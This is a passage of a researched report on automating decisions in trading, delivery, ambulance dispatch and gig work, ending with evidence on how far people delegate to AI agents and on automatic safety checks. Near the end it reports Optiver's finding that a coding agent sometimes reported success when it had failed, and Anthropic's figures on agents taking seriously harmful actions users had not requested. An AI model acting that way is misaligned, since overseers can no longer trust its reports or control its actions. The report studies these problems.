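Amazon has had less success with software that manages people. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that warehouse managers ignored a program's advice on where to put workers and asked their superiors to switch off its controls. They complained that it pulled people away from areas that needed more workers. Amazon concluded that the program could not deliver its benefits if nobody followed it. It had discouraged overrides in stock ordering for the same reason.

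### Fuel, time and volume

Fuel was a small part of what UPS gained from its routing software, ORION, although companies like to advertise fuel savings. ORION was expected to save 10 million gallons a year, worth $30 million at $3 a gallon, or about a tenth of the total gain. Most of the rest came from saving drivers' time. One minute per driver per day was worth $14.6 million a year, and UPS paid its drivers more than most of its competitors did.

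Online shopping increased the number of deliveries and made routes harder to plan. Customers wanted parcels within a set time window or wanted to redirect them at short notice, and each such promise added a constraint to the route. Volume could double between Thanksgiving and Christmas. In ride-hailing, thousands of requests arrive each minute. At Amazon, a 5 percent margin left little money to pay people to consider each of 20 million products.

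Large companies could also spread the cost of the software over far more decisions. A firm that cut seven miles a day from the route of each of its 50 vans would save about $315,000 a year, at the same $3.60 a mile. That could pay for a subscription to another company's routing program, but not for a $295 million project.

### AI agents in freight

Until recently, most of this software needed structured data, such as addresses, times and quantities, but freight brokers work with emails and phone calls. A broker finds a truck for a company that has goods to move, and keeps the difference between what the company pays and what the carrier charges.

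Suppose a furniture maker pays a broker $2,000 to move a load from Chicago to Dallas, and a trucking firm agrees to carry it for $1,700. The broker's $300 margin has to cover the cost of answering every enquiry, including those that don't lead to a sale. If an employee earning $30 an hour spends 15 minutes on each quote and wins one in ten, quoting costs $75 for each load won, a quarter of the margin.

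AI agents can read the emails, pick out the places, date and weight, get a price from the broker's pricing software and reply. Other agents talk to trucking firms by phone, bargain up to a set limit and book the load. By 2025 C.H. Robinson, one of the largest American brokers, was using agents to quote prices and process orders, and start-ups such as HappyRobot were selling agents that make the phone calls. C.H. Robinson counted more than 3 million tasks completed by its agents. But one load can involve a quote, an order, a collection appointment and several checks on the truck's progress, so this count does not show how many loads were handled without a person.

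A price limit works like the hard block that Citigroup lacked. If the agent may pay up to $1,800 and the trucking firm insists on $1,900, the call goes to an employee. Limits do not catch every mistake, though. An agent that reads a request for Portland, Oregon, as Portland, Maine, will quote a normal price for the wrong trip.

Brokers also have to check that a trucking firm is what it appears to be. FreightWaves advertised an October 2026 compliance meeting for brokers with fraud and cargo theft on the programme. An agent that books loads in seconds can book one with a thief just as quickly unless it checks the firm's identity first. After the booking, the last person who can stop the theft is the worker at the loading dock, who sees which truck has arrived.

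## What failed in automated dispatch, and how did workers and regulators respond?

In October 1992 the London Ambulance Service switched to a dispatch system that gave staff few ways to correct mistakes, and had to abandon it the next day. Most of the account below comes from the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993).

### Ambulances without a dispatcher

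Under the old method, a control assistant wrote each emergency call on a paper form, found the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. An allocator for that part of London picked an ambulance, using notes on where each one was, and a dispatcher sent it by telephone or radio. National standards allowed three minutes for all of this.

Managers hoped a computer could dispatch an ambulance in under a minute in simple cases. Radio equipment would track every ambulance, and crews would press buttons to report that they had set off, arrived or become free. The software would then propose an ambulance for each call. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker could accept the proposal and send it without consulting an allocator. This was level 5 on the scale of automation, further than any other British emergency service had gone, but the call taker had little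 information on which to base a refusal.

The service was missing national response standards by a wide margin. Its managers told bidders that the starting date of January 8, 1992 was not negotiable, and hired a small software company that had never built a similar system. The company missed the date, so the service introduced the system in pieces. During these trials the software sometimes failed to find the nearest ambulance, and a faulty formula hid every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. Staff coped because they still had paper records and could override the software's choice.

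At 7 a.m. on October 26, managers took away the paper and told staff to use only the software's proposals. They also merged three regional desks into one for the whole city and separated allocators from the radio operators they had worked beside. The suppliers had not yet fixed 81 reported faults, two of which the service classed as severe.

### How wrong locations multiplied

The software needed nearly perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. Radio blackspots, faulty equipment and crews too busy to press the right button all caused errors in its records. Staff could cope with the errors early in the morning, when there were few calls.

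Suppose 5 percent of crews' reports go wrong and staff can correct ten records an hour. At 100 reports an hour, staff easily fix all five errors. At 300 there are 15, so five more wrong records pile up every hour. In London, the wrong records also caused further errors and delays:

- The software sent ambulances that were too far away, or sent two to the same address, which left fewer for the next call.
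- With fewer ambulances free nearby, it had to search a wider area, which slowed it down.
- Each inconsistency produced a message for staff to deal with. Messages that nobody dealt with produced more messages, until they scrolled off the screen.
- People who had waited too long rang again. The average time to answer a call peaked at about ten minutes.
- Frustrated crews pressed buttons in the wrong order or took a different vehicle from the one the software had assigned, which made the records worse.

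At one point staff cleared the queue of messages to speed the system up, and probably lost track of some patients as a result.

In the flash crash of 2010, a five-second pause in trading broke a similar loop, but nobody can pause heart attacks.

The service carried fewer patients on each of the two days than its October average, although managers suggested the days had been unusually busy. Many of the extra calls came from people asking where their ambulance was. Managers also accused crews of deliberately misusing the system, but the South West Thames inquiry found only circumstantial evidence of this and thought it could have been at most one cause among many. The computer had worked as its designers intended, but the design was at fault.

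### Back to paper, and a slower second attempt

On the afternoon of October 27, staff returned to a mixed method. They took calls on the computer, printed the details, and chose an ambulance by contacting the nearest station. This worked fairly well for a week. Shortly after 2 a.m. on November 4, the computer froze. A programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little of the server's memory each time the service sent an ambulance, and after three weeks none was left. The backup server did not take over, because nobody had tested it with the printers, which managers had added as a stopgap. Staff played back the voice recordings to make sure they had not lost any calls, then switched entirely to paper.

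The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* describes ambulances that took several hours to arrive. Some newspapers linked deaths to the breakdown. The inquiry replied that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death, but this does not mean that nobody was harmed.

Dispatching ambulances on paper was also dangerous. In June 1994, 11-year-old Nasima Begum died of complications from a kidney condition after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. A second inquiry blamed weak management, poor distribution of staff and an almost complete lack of modern technology.

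The first inquiry had recommended automating in steps. The service should first computerise call taking, then give allocators reliable information on vehicles, and only then test software that suggested an ambulance. Call takers should send ambulances themselves only once staff had complete confidence in those suggestions.

In early 1996 the service introduced a new system that only helped staff take calls. Fitzgerald and Russo (2005), in *The turnaround of the London Ambulance Service Computer-Aided Despatch system (LASCAD)*, attribute its success to factors missing from the first project, including prototypes, thorough testing, and a timetable that depended on staff accepting the system. Ambulances reached 36 percent of emergencies within eight minutes in the last quarter of 1996, up from 16 percent in 1995. The service had also received extra money and reorganised its shifts, so the software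 accounts for only part of the improvement.

The London Ambulance Service replaced that system with a commercial package in March 2012, after a failed attempt in June 2011, according to The Register's *London ambulances on second try with CommandPoint 999 software* (2012). After a fault on New Year's Day 2017, the control room had to work on paper for several hours, according to the service's *Report on the New Year’s Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage* (2017). By then the service had contingency plans for such faults.

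### Nike's wrong shoes

Londoners noticed the ambulance failure within hours, but mistakes in ordering stock can take months to show up. In June 2000 Nike began using software from i2 Technologies to forecast demand and plan production. The software's plans had too many pairs of some slow-selling shoes and too few of popular ones. In February 2001 Nike warned that it would miss its profit target and put the lost sales at up to $100 million. Its shares fell by about a fifth.

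Nike blamed the software, while the supplier said Nike had customised it too heavily and ignored advice on how to introduce it. Both may be right, since an unfamiliar program with many custom changes is hard to test.

The software was closer to decision support than to full automation, because staff could in principle have rejected its plans. But a planner responsible for thousands of combinations of style, colour and size cannot check each number. Overseas factories also need their orders months ahead, so the company had committed to the shoes long before any shop could report that they weren't selling.

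### Prices during a siege

Ride-hailing apps raise prices when requests outnumber available drivers, which attracts more drivers and discourages passengers who can wait. On December 15, 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people tried to leave the area, Uber's prices rose to about four times their normal level, with a minimum fare of 100 Australian dollars. Uber first defended the increase as a way to bring in drivers. Within hours it made rides out of the centre free and promised to refund people who had already paid.

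The pricing software had data on requests and drivers but none on the siege in Sydney. Higher prices can get more people home on a busy Saturday night, but during the siege people had to pay more to flee, and drivers were offered more money to approach the danger.

Uber already had a cap for such events in the United States. In July 2014 it agreed with New York's attorney general to limit prices during emergencies, in line with a state law against price gouging. The company would look at the previous 60 days, leave out the three days with the highest prices, and charge no more than the highest price on the remaining days. If the four highest daily peaks had been 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 2.8, the limit would be 2.8 times the normal fare.

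A cap like this takes effect only after somebody declares an emergency. After the London Bridge attack of June 2017, Uber's staff again had to switch off the higher fares by hand, and the company refunded passengers. India avoided this problem with a permanent limit, which its national guidelines set at 1.5 times the base fare in 2020 and raised to twice the base fare in 2025. However, a permanent limit may leave too few drivers on ordinary busy nights.

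### Dismissal by software

Amazon Flex drivers deliver parcels in their own cars and book their shifts through an app. In June 2021 Bloomberg reported that software rated these drivers on things like punctuality and could end their contracts by automated email. Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old driver and army veteran in Phoenix, said the software had penalized him for parcels he couldn't deliver because apartment buildings were locked. Drivers had ten days to appeal, and those who lost could pay $200 for arbitration. Former managers told Bloomberg that Amazon knew the software would make mistakes but thought it cheaper to accept them than to pay people to investigate. Amazon dismissed the drivers' accounts as anecdotal.

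Even an accurate program can dismiss many innocent people if few workers cheat. Suppose 1 percent of a company's 100,000 drivers cheat, and its software catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest drivers. The software removes 950 cheats and 990 honest drivers, so about half of those who lose their income have done nothing wrong.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and the companies later cleared nearly half of these workers, or about one in seven respondents. The true rate is uncertain because people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, and workers can't always tell whether software or a person closed their account. Human Rights Watch also interviewed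 drivers in a dozen countries who said they had accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings.

### Phones in the trees

Drivers have found ways to influence the software that manages them. In *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) interviewed Uber and Lyft drivers who switched the app off to avoid requests from certain areas. Some who wanted a break without going offline parked among other drivers so that the software would send the next request to another driver.

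In 2020 Bloomberg reported that people were hanging phones in trees outside Amazon delivery stations and Whole Foods shops near Chicago. The dispatch software favoured nearby drivers, and the phones were closer than drivers parked down the road. These drivers gave the system wrong locations on purpose, whereas the wrong locations in London had mostly been accidental. At Reagan National Airport near Washington, drivers told a television station in 2019 that they all turned off their apps just before a flight landed, waited for the price to rise, and then turned them on again.

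These tricks took work away from other drivers or money from passengers. They also put false data into the software, so a company that uses that data to judge drivers may punish the wrong ones.

### When the driver knows better

Some evidence suggests that software should learn from the people it directs. Amazon's 2021 competition for routing algorithms scored entries by how closely they matched routes its drivers had driven. The winning team noticed that drivers tended to finish one small zone before starting the next, and built this habit into a conventional program for finding short routes. The result shows that drivers have shared habits that are not captured by finding the shortest route. But because the score measured resemblance to drivers' routes rather than time or fuel, the result does not show that those routes were faster or used less fuel.

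The London case is stronger evidence because the same faulty software was usable for months while staff could override it, then failed within two days once they no longer could.

Overrides can also be expensive. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer where staff could change a program's stocking recommendations. Their changes lowered profits by 5.77 percent overall, although they helped with products whose sales were still growing and for which the program had little history. In delivery, habits that added half a mile to each driver's day would cost UPS about $25 million a year, based on its estimate of what a mile is worth.

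An override can also harm people other than the person who makes it. London's ambulance stations had long chosen which crew to send. When they kept doing so under the new system, the computer's records were wrong for both the crew it had assigned and the crew that went. An override is most likely to help when the person knows something missing from the data, such as a locked gate, and can report it so that the next plan takes it into account.

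### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) in 2024 and required member states to write its rules into their own laws by December 2, 2026. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

Part of the directive concerns employment status. If a platform controls how people work, the law presumes they are employees unless the company proves otherwise. The rest concerns software, and much of it also protects self-employed workers.

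| Matter | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Suspending or dismissing a worker | A human being must make the decision |
| Other important decisions, such as refusing to pay for a job | The worker can ask for an explanation and a human review, and the platform must reply within two weeks |
| Automated monitoring and ratings | The platform must tell workers how the systems work and what they measure |
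| Data on workers' emotional or psychological state | The platform may not process it |
| Major changes to the systems | The platform must consult workers' representatives first |

Software may therefore still assign a delivery without anyone's approval, but it may only recommend a dismissal. The rule would do little to protect workers if one employee clicked through hundreds of dismissals a day, as the Citigroup trader did with his 711 warnings. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring platforms to give reviewers the training and authority to override the software, and by protecting them from punishment when they do.

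Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as having met the deadline for implementing the Platform Work Directive. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the requirements. According to Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, the Czech government had published a draft law in August, and its main provisions were due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

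The presumption of employment may not solve a problem in Germany, where many food couriers work for subcontractors. These couriers can have an employer on paper while the platform's app directs their work. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a proposal from the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, to make delivery platforms employ their couriers directly.

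*Delivery workers demand stronger protections as Greece prepares to adopt EU platform* (Simits, 2026) reports that fourteen Greek delivery unions sent their government a list of demands in October, asking for more than the minimum protections. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) describes warnings from unions elsewhere that some governments plan to use the new law to weaken protections workers already have.

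The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late in putting directives into national law. In 2025 it ordered Germany to pay €34 million for its delay with a directive on whistle-blowers. That is a modest sum for a large country, so the threat of a fine may do little to make countries act faster.

### Courts and rules outside the directive

Workers had already won several cases without the directive. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed earlier ones, even because of illness or a strike. The same year, Spain's Supreme Court decided that couriers for the delivery app Glovo were employees.

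EU data protection law has also limited decisions made solely by software since 2018. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied it to Uber in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers the company had accused of fraud and dismissed. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. A fine that large could make it cheaper for a company to have people review dismissals, whereas a single driver's claim for lost earnings would not.

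Since January 2025, Seattle has required app companies to give most workers 14 days' notice before deactivating their accounts, and to have a person review the decision if the worker objects. In Australia, people who have worked regularly through a platform for at least six months can ask the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, to restore an account that the company closed unfairly. In 2026 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted the first global treaty on platform work, which binds only countries that ratify it.

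## How long did each shift take, and what set its pace?

In share trading, 32 years passed between Thomas Peterffy's first option-pricing model and fast programs making most US trades. In delivery, 30 years passed between Mobil's dispatching program and the year most UPS drivers followed computer-made routes. The shift in advertising took about 18 years from the first ad networks. The dates in the table come from prominent examples, and there may be earlier ones.

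| Milestone | Share trading | Display advertising | Delivery and dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First advisory tool | 1977: Peterffy's model | None clear | 1985: Mobil's program |
| First unattended action | Between 1982 and 1987: Peterffy's automated trading | 1996: ad networks; 2009: bids on single impressions | 2008: first depot using ORION, UPS's routing software |
| Majority use | About 2009 | 2014 or earlier | 2015 at UPS; no reliable figure for the industry |
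| First large failure | October 1987 | Methbot's fake readers, 2014–2016 | London's ambulances, October 1992 |
| First binding rule | 1988: market-wide halts | None for automated buying in general; a 2022 settlement covers Meta's housing ads | 2014: New York's limit on Uber's emergency prices |

The date when automated systems came to handle most trading comes from a figure in Markets Media, a trade publication, which put high-frequency firms at 60 percent of US share trading in 2009. Automated trading as a whole probably passed half a little earlier.

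Advertising barely had an advisory stage, because an impression is worth too little for anyone to read advice about it. In trading and logistics, people were still approving each action when the first large failure happened. Traders in 1987 placed the orders that formulas specified, and London's call takers accepted the ambulances that software proposed.

### Slow development, fast rollout

UPS spent about ten years developing its ORION software, from 2003 to 2013, and then planned to complete the large rollout in three, by 2016. Only 3 percent of UPS's drivers used the software in 2012, which was a poor guide to how much its use would grow over the next three years.

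Trading had a similar delay for a different reason. The technology existed by 1977, but the members who owned the New York Stock Exchange kept people in the process for almost three more decades.

### Measuring the speed of adoption

Comparing percentage points is a poor way to measure speed, because a share usually rises slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. The log-odds growth rate allows for this. It is the yearly change in the following quantity:

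Log-odds = ln(share ÷ (1 − share))

On this scale, going from 10 to 20 percent is as large a step as going from 80 to 90 percent. For programmatic display advertising, Mitchell-Wolf gives 51.7 percent for 2014 and a forecast of 90.0 percent for 2026:

- 2014: ln(0.517 ÷ 0.483) = 0.07
- 2026: ln(0.900 ÷ 0.100) = 2.20
- Growth rate: (2.20 − 0.07) ÷ 12 = 0.18 a year

If the log-odds of a share grow at a constant rate, the share takes 4.39 divided by that rate to go from 10 to 90 percent, because ln(9) − ln(1/9) = 4.39. For programmatic advertising, that is about 25 years. The table shows the same calculation for other shares.

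| What the share counts | Start | End | Growth rate per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPS drivers using ORION | 13% (2013) | 70% (2015) | 1.37 | 3 |
| High-frequency share of US share trading | 20% (2005) | 60% (2009) | 0.45 | 10 |
| Automated share of metals futures | 54.1% (2014–2016) | 67.6% (2016–2018) | 0.29 | 15 |
| Programmatic share of display ad spending | 51.7% (2014) | 90.0% (2026, forecast) | 0.18 | 25 |
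| Electronic share of currency trading | About 59% (2022) | 59% (2025) | About 0 | Never |

The metals figures are averages over two-year periods whose midpoints are two years apart, so the change is divided by two.

These rates are much less precise than they look. They count different things: drivers at one company, shares traded, futures contracts and money. The currency figure covers trades in which a customer asks dealers for prices on a screen and picks one, so it is weak evidence of whether a person or a program made the decision. UPS could also tell its drivers to use ORION, but nobody could tell every advertiser to buy through software.

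Most of the rates are also calculated from only two points, so small errors can change them noticeably. If the programmatic share reaches 88 percent in 2026 instead of 90, the estimate rises from 25 years to 27. Two points also can't show whether a change was gradual or sudden. Haynes and Roberts found that in gold and silver futures, trades with a program on only one side gave way to trades with programs on both sides at the start of the second period. The rate of 0.29 a year may therefore reflect a single jump rather than a steady change.

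Finally, growth often slows or reverses. The automated share of currency futures trading, already 82.7 percent, grew at only 0.06 a year over the same periods as metals. High-frequency trading is a clearer example. At its 2005–2009 growth rate, it would have reached 90 percent of US share trading in 2013, but according to Markets Media, it had fallen to 50 percent by 2014.

### What set the pace

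Seven conditions plausibly made adoption faster or slower. The table compares them in one example from each industry.

| Condition | US share trading | Programmatic ads | UPS routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable result | Price against a benchmark | Clicks and sales, often wrongly credited | Miles and minutes |
| Fast feedback | Seconds to hours | Hours to weeks | One day |
| Small, reversible errors | Usually small; exchanges cancel only extreme trades | Fractions of a cent, rarely refunded | A few extra miles |
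| Standard interfaces | Spread from the 1990s | A common bidding format from 2010 | UPS had to correct its own maps |
| Rivals who automate | Strong pressure | Strong pressure | Weaker pressure |
| Who pays for errors | Trading firms and their clients | Mostly advertisers and publishers | UPS and its customers |
| Who can refuse | Exchange members, until rules and rivals weakened them | Advertisers, by buying elsewhere | Drivers, within limits |

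A measurable result mattered in all three cases, but the measure did not have to be right, because an improving number was enough to justify buying more. Advertisers moved money to software that produced cheap clicks, even when bots had made the clicks.

Companies could also get feedback without live use. Amazon replayed the previous year's orders and compared the software's choices with its staff's. Otherwise it might have waited months to learn whether an order of stock was too large, as Nike did with its shoes. London's ambulance service got feedback within hours and still failed, so fast feedback helps only if somebody can correct the errors before they do harm.

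Where errors were small, firms could learn from them without losing much. This explanation fits advertising and parcel routes well but trading less well, because many small trades can add up to a loss like Knight Capital's. Trading firms still automated quickly, probably because each trade looked small and their rivals were already automating.

Standard interfaces fit the evidence better as an explanation of the pace. Real-time bidding spread after exchanges agreed on a format for bids, and electronic networks gave trading programs prices they could act on. UPS had no such standard, and work on its maps slowed the rollout.

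Competition explains the pace of automation in trading and advertising better than in delivery. A market maker with slow prices loses money to faster traders within seconds, but a parcel company with slightly longer routes does not lose its parcels to a rival that day. Yet UPS had the fastest rollout in the table, so competition seems to matter less when a company can simply change how its employees work.

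Who pays for mistakes seems to explain how long a failure lasts better than how quickly software spreads. Advertising partly fits the idea that adoption is fastest where somebody else pays. But high-frequency trading firms paid for many of their own mistakes and grew faster from 2005 to 2009 than programmatic advertising did after 2014. This comparison is weak because the two rates cover different stages of growth.

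The longest delay was at the NYSE, because its members could refuse automation. They held out until Regulation NMS, the SEC's 2005 trading rules, and the exchange then lost most of its trading within five years. UPS made drivers less likely to refuse by keeping routes familiar, while Amazon made it more work for managers to change an order.

Currency trading does not fit this list. Prices are easy to measure, feedback is immediate, and many rivals have automated, yet the electronic share of trading did not grow between 2022 and 2025. BIS counts more than 15 platforms on which a customer can deal electronically with several dealers, but customers still phone dealers for large or unusual trades, where an error would cost the most. BIS expects more electronic trading in forwards and swaps over the three years after 2025, so the pause may not last.

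Three histories are too few to show how much each of the seven conditions matters, especially since several usually occur together. The evidence is strongest for standard interfaces and the power to refuse, because adoption sped up soon after each of these changed.

### Is human approval a stable stage?

In 1983, Bainbridge gave a reason to doubt that it is sensible to stop at having software recommend and a person approve. If a company installs a computer because it makes some decisions better or faster than the operator, an operator asked to check those decisions cannot redo the calculations in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

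Operators also get worse at judging, because skills fade without practice. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, experience that the next generation would lack. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge wrote about factories and cockpits, but later experiments found similar problems in office work. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and randomly varied the quality of their AI recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications and were less accurate than recruiters with the worse AI.

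Dell'Acqua's model shows how this can happen. Suppose a recruiter who reads an application closely always judges it correctly, but finds the effort as unpleasant as a 20 percent risk of being wrong. If the AI's signal implies a 70 percent chance that the candidate is good, the recruiter reads closely and judges correctly. If a better AI raises the chance to 85 percent, the recruiter accepts the candidate without reading and is wrong 15 percent of the time. A perfect AI would eliminate these errors, so the risk is greatest when the AI is good but not perfect.

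The effort of correcting a mistake can also lead people to accept it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. People who had to enter a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

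The clearest recent figures are about Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests to act. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

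Anthropic wanted to replace these approvals. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. But that doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes were the same at the start. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default on most of its subscription plans, so people on those plans no longer approve each action unless they choose to.

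People were much more careful with larger decisions. When Claude Code presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39 percent of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that over-reliance varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

In all three industries, human approval disappeared or became a formality for small, frequent decisions, such as the child orders in a large trade or the bids for single impressions. It survived for large, rare ones, such as which shares a fund buys or which publisher an advertiser makes a deal with. Law can also preserve it, at least formally, as the EU's Platform Work Directive does for dismissals.

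### Did failures slow adoption?

Some failures stopped particular uses of software. After the 1987 crash, several funds suspended or cancelled their portfolio insurance. The London Ambulance Service went back to paper in 1992 and took about 20 years to install a lasting system that did more than help with calls.

London's managers did not give up on computers, however. In 1993 the health secretary told MPs that the inquiry blamed the failures largely on the pace of installation (Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, 1993). On the same day, a minister told the House of Lords that a new technology director would oversee a staged return to computer dispatch (Hansard, 1993). When the service installed a new system in 2012, it ran three live tests before switching over at 3 a.m. (Digital Health, *LAS gets CommandPoint live*, 2012).

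High-frequency trading also declined after the flash crash of 2010, but probably for other reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*, a June 2014 report for the US Congress, cites an estimate that the firms' yearly revenue from US shares fell from about $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.3 billion in 2014. It lists competition among the firms, higher fees for fast connections to exchanges, and lower trading volumes as explanations. Other traders had also bought better software, so the decline did not return trading decisions to people. Automation in most futures markets kept rising after 2014.

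Advertising failures changed where advertisers spent their money more than how much of their ad buying was automated. Brands left YouTube for a time in 2017, and many buyers moved from open auctions to private deals, but the share of advertising bought programmatically kept growing. It might have grown faster without the failures, but there is no comparison group to test that.

Failures did not always lead to binding rules either. In December 2015, the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required checks on orders at the trading firm, the broker and the exchange. The CFTC (2020) withdrew the proposal nearly five years later. The commissioners' vote was three to two, according to the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), which had commented on the proposal. By then, programs made most trades in the main groups of US futures.

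## How much do people and firms now delegate to AI agents?

Programmers delegate more to AI agents than people in any other field with good figures. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and no other field made up more than a few percent. The study counted each tool call, such as editing a file or sending an email, as one action. This exaggerates programming's lead, because a coding agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times as much as an agent that grants one refund.

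### Programmers who stopped approving each step

The most detailed evidence on users comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because the company can follow each session from start to finish. In a study covering late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent.

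Experienced users had moved from approving the agent's actions to supervising them. They interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving a message and stopping. The most common reason for interrupting, accounting for 32 percent of interruptions, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it.

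The study included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before it came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have been more willing than others to let the agent run from the start, so the study does not show that an ordinary user's trust doubles with practice.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. The increase was smooth, even when Anthropic released new models, so the company concluded that users were giving its models less freedom than the models could handle. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter, possibly because the number of users doubled within weeks and the newcomers were more cautious.

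By June 2026, many people using Claude Code no longer approved each of its actions. In its August announcement about permissions, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything, including deleting files or sending them elsewhere.

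In a test where human testers rejected 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, the automatic check that Anthropic then made the default blocked 89 percent. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This fallback resembles the European limit on a trading program's repeated executions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their mode and may have used each for different kinds of work. On October 22, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, so it will also cover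 people who are not programmers.

Software is also starting to replace the second person who checks code. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes a Meta system that puts low-risk code changes into use after safety checks, a risk score and a review by an AI model. PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for machine learning, now lets an AI reviewer approve some changes by its own maintainers. People still review risky changes. Knight Capital lacked a second check in 2012. Software can cheaply provide one for every change, although an AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code.

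### Trials and unattended use

Fewer figures exist for other kinds of work. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, cites a March 2026 survey of 650 technology leaders at large companies. It says 78 percent had agent trials under way, but only 14 percent had expanded one into full production use. The main obstacles included difficulty connecting agents to existing systems and a lack of tools for monitoring them. The 14 percent figure does not measure unattended use, because an agent in production may still need a person's approval for everything it does.

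Anthropic's February study came closer to separating automation from assistance. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies had built on its Claude models. Claude then judged, from the context of each call, whether a person was involved, and found signs of human involvement in 73 percent of the calls. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent for the most complex.

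About 27 percent of the calls appeared to have no person involved. The true share could be higher, because Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes judged that a person was involved when none was, but almost never missed one. It could also be lower, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

A separate Anthropic study, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, reports that coding agents' activity had more than doubled since late 2025, measured by the share of projects they were active in on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. This shows how fast the tools are spreading, but it doesn't measure how much of the agents' code programmers check.

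### Agents inside trading firms

General-purpose AI models usually take seconds to respond, which is too slow for trading where milliseconds decide which firm wins. Trading firms have found them more useful for writing trading programs.

Optiver, a market maker based in Amsterdam, used agents to build the separate software it needs for each new exchange it joins. This software logs in, keeps the connection alive and passes messages to the rest of the firm's systems. The work is repetitive, but mistakes over small differences between exchanges can be expensive.

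Optiver's *Engineering the Agentic SDLC* (the initials stand for software development lifecycle) reports that an ordinary coding agent got only about halfway. It could not see important parts of the system, filled the gaps with poor workarounds, and sometimes reported success when it had failed. The firm responded in several ways:

- It recorded real traffic from the exchange and built tests from it, because the exchange's documentation listed the possible messages but did not show what happened when somebody sent them.
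- It divided the job into phases, and ordinary code checked the results of each phase before the agent could start the next.
- It gave the agent only the information it needed for the current phase.

The agent could still choose how to write the software, but it no longer judged whether the software worked. Optiver says this cut engineering effort by 85 percent and time by 75 percent, and that about 90 percent of the output was ready for review. These are the firm's own figures for a single, well-understood kind of task. People still review the design and make decisions about risk.

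Some agents may also be trading. One group of tool calls in Anthropic's sample consisted of cryptocurrency trades for profit, which Claude rated among the most autonomous, at 7.7 out of 10. But Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated.

### Agents that buy advertising

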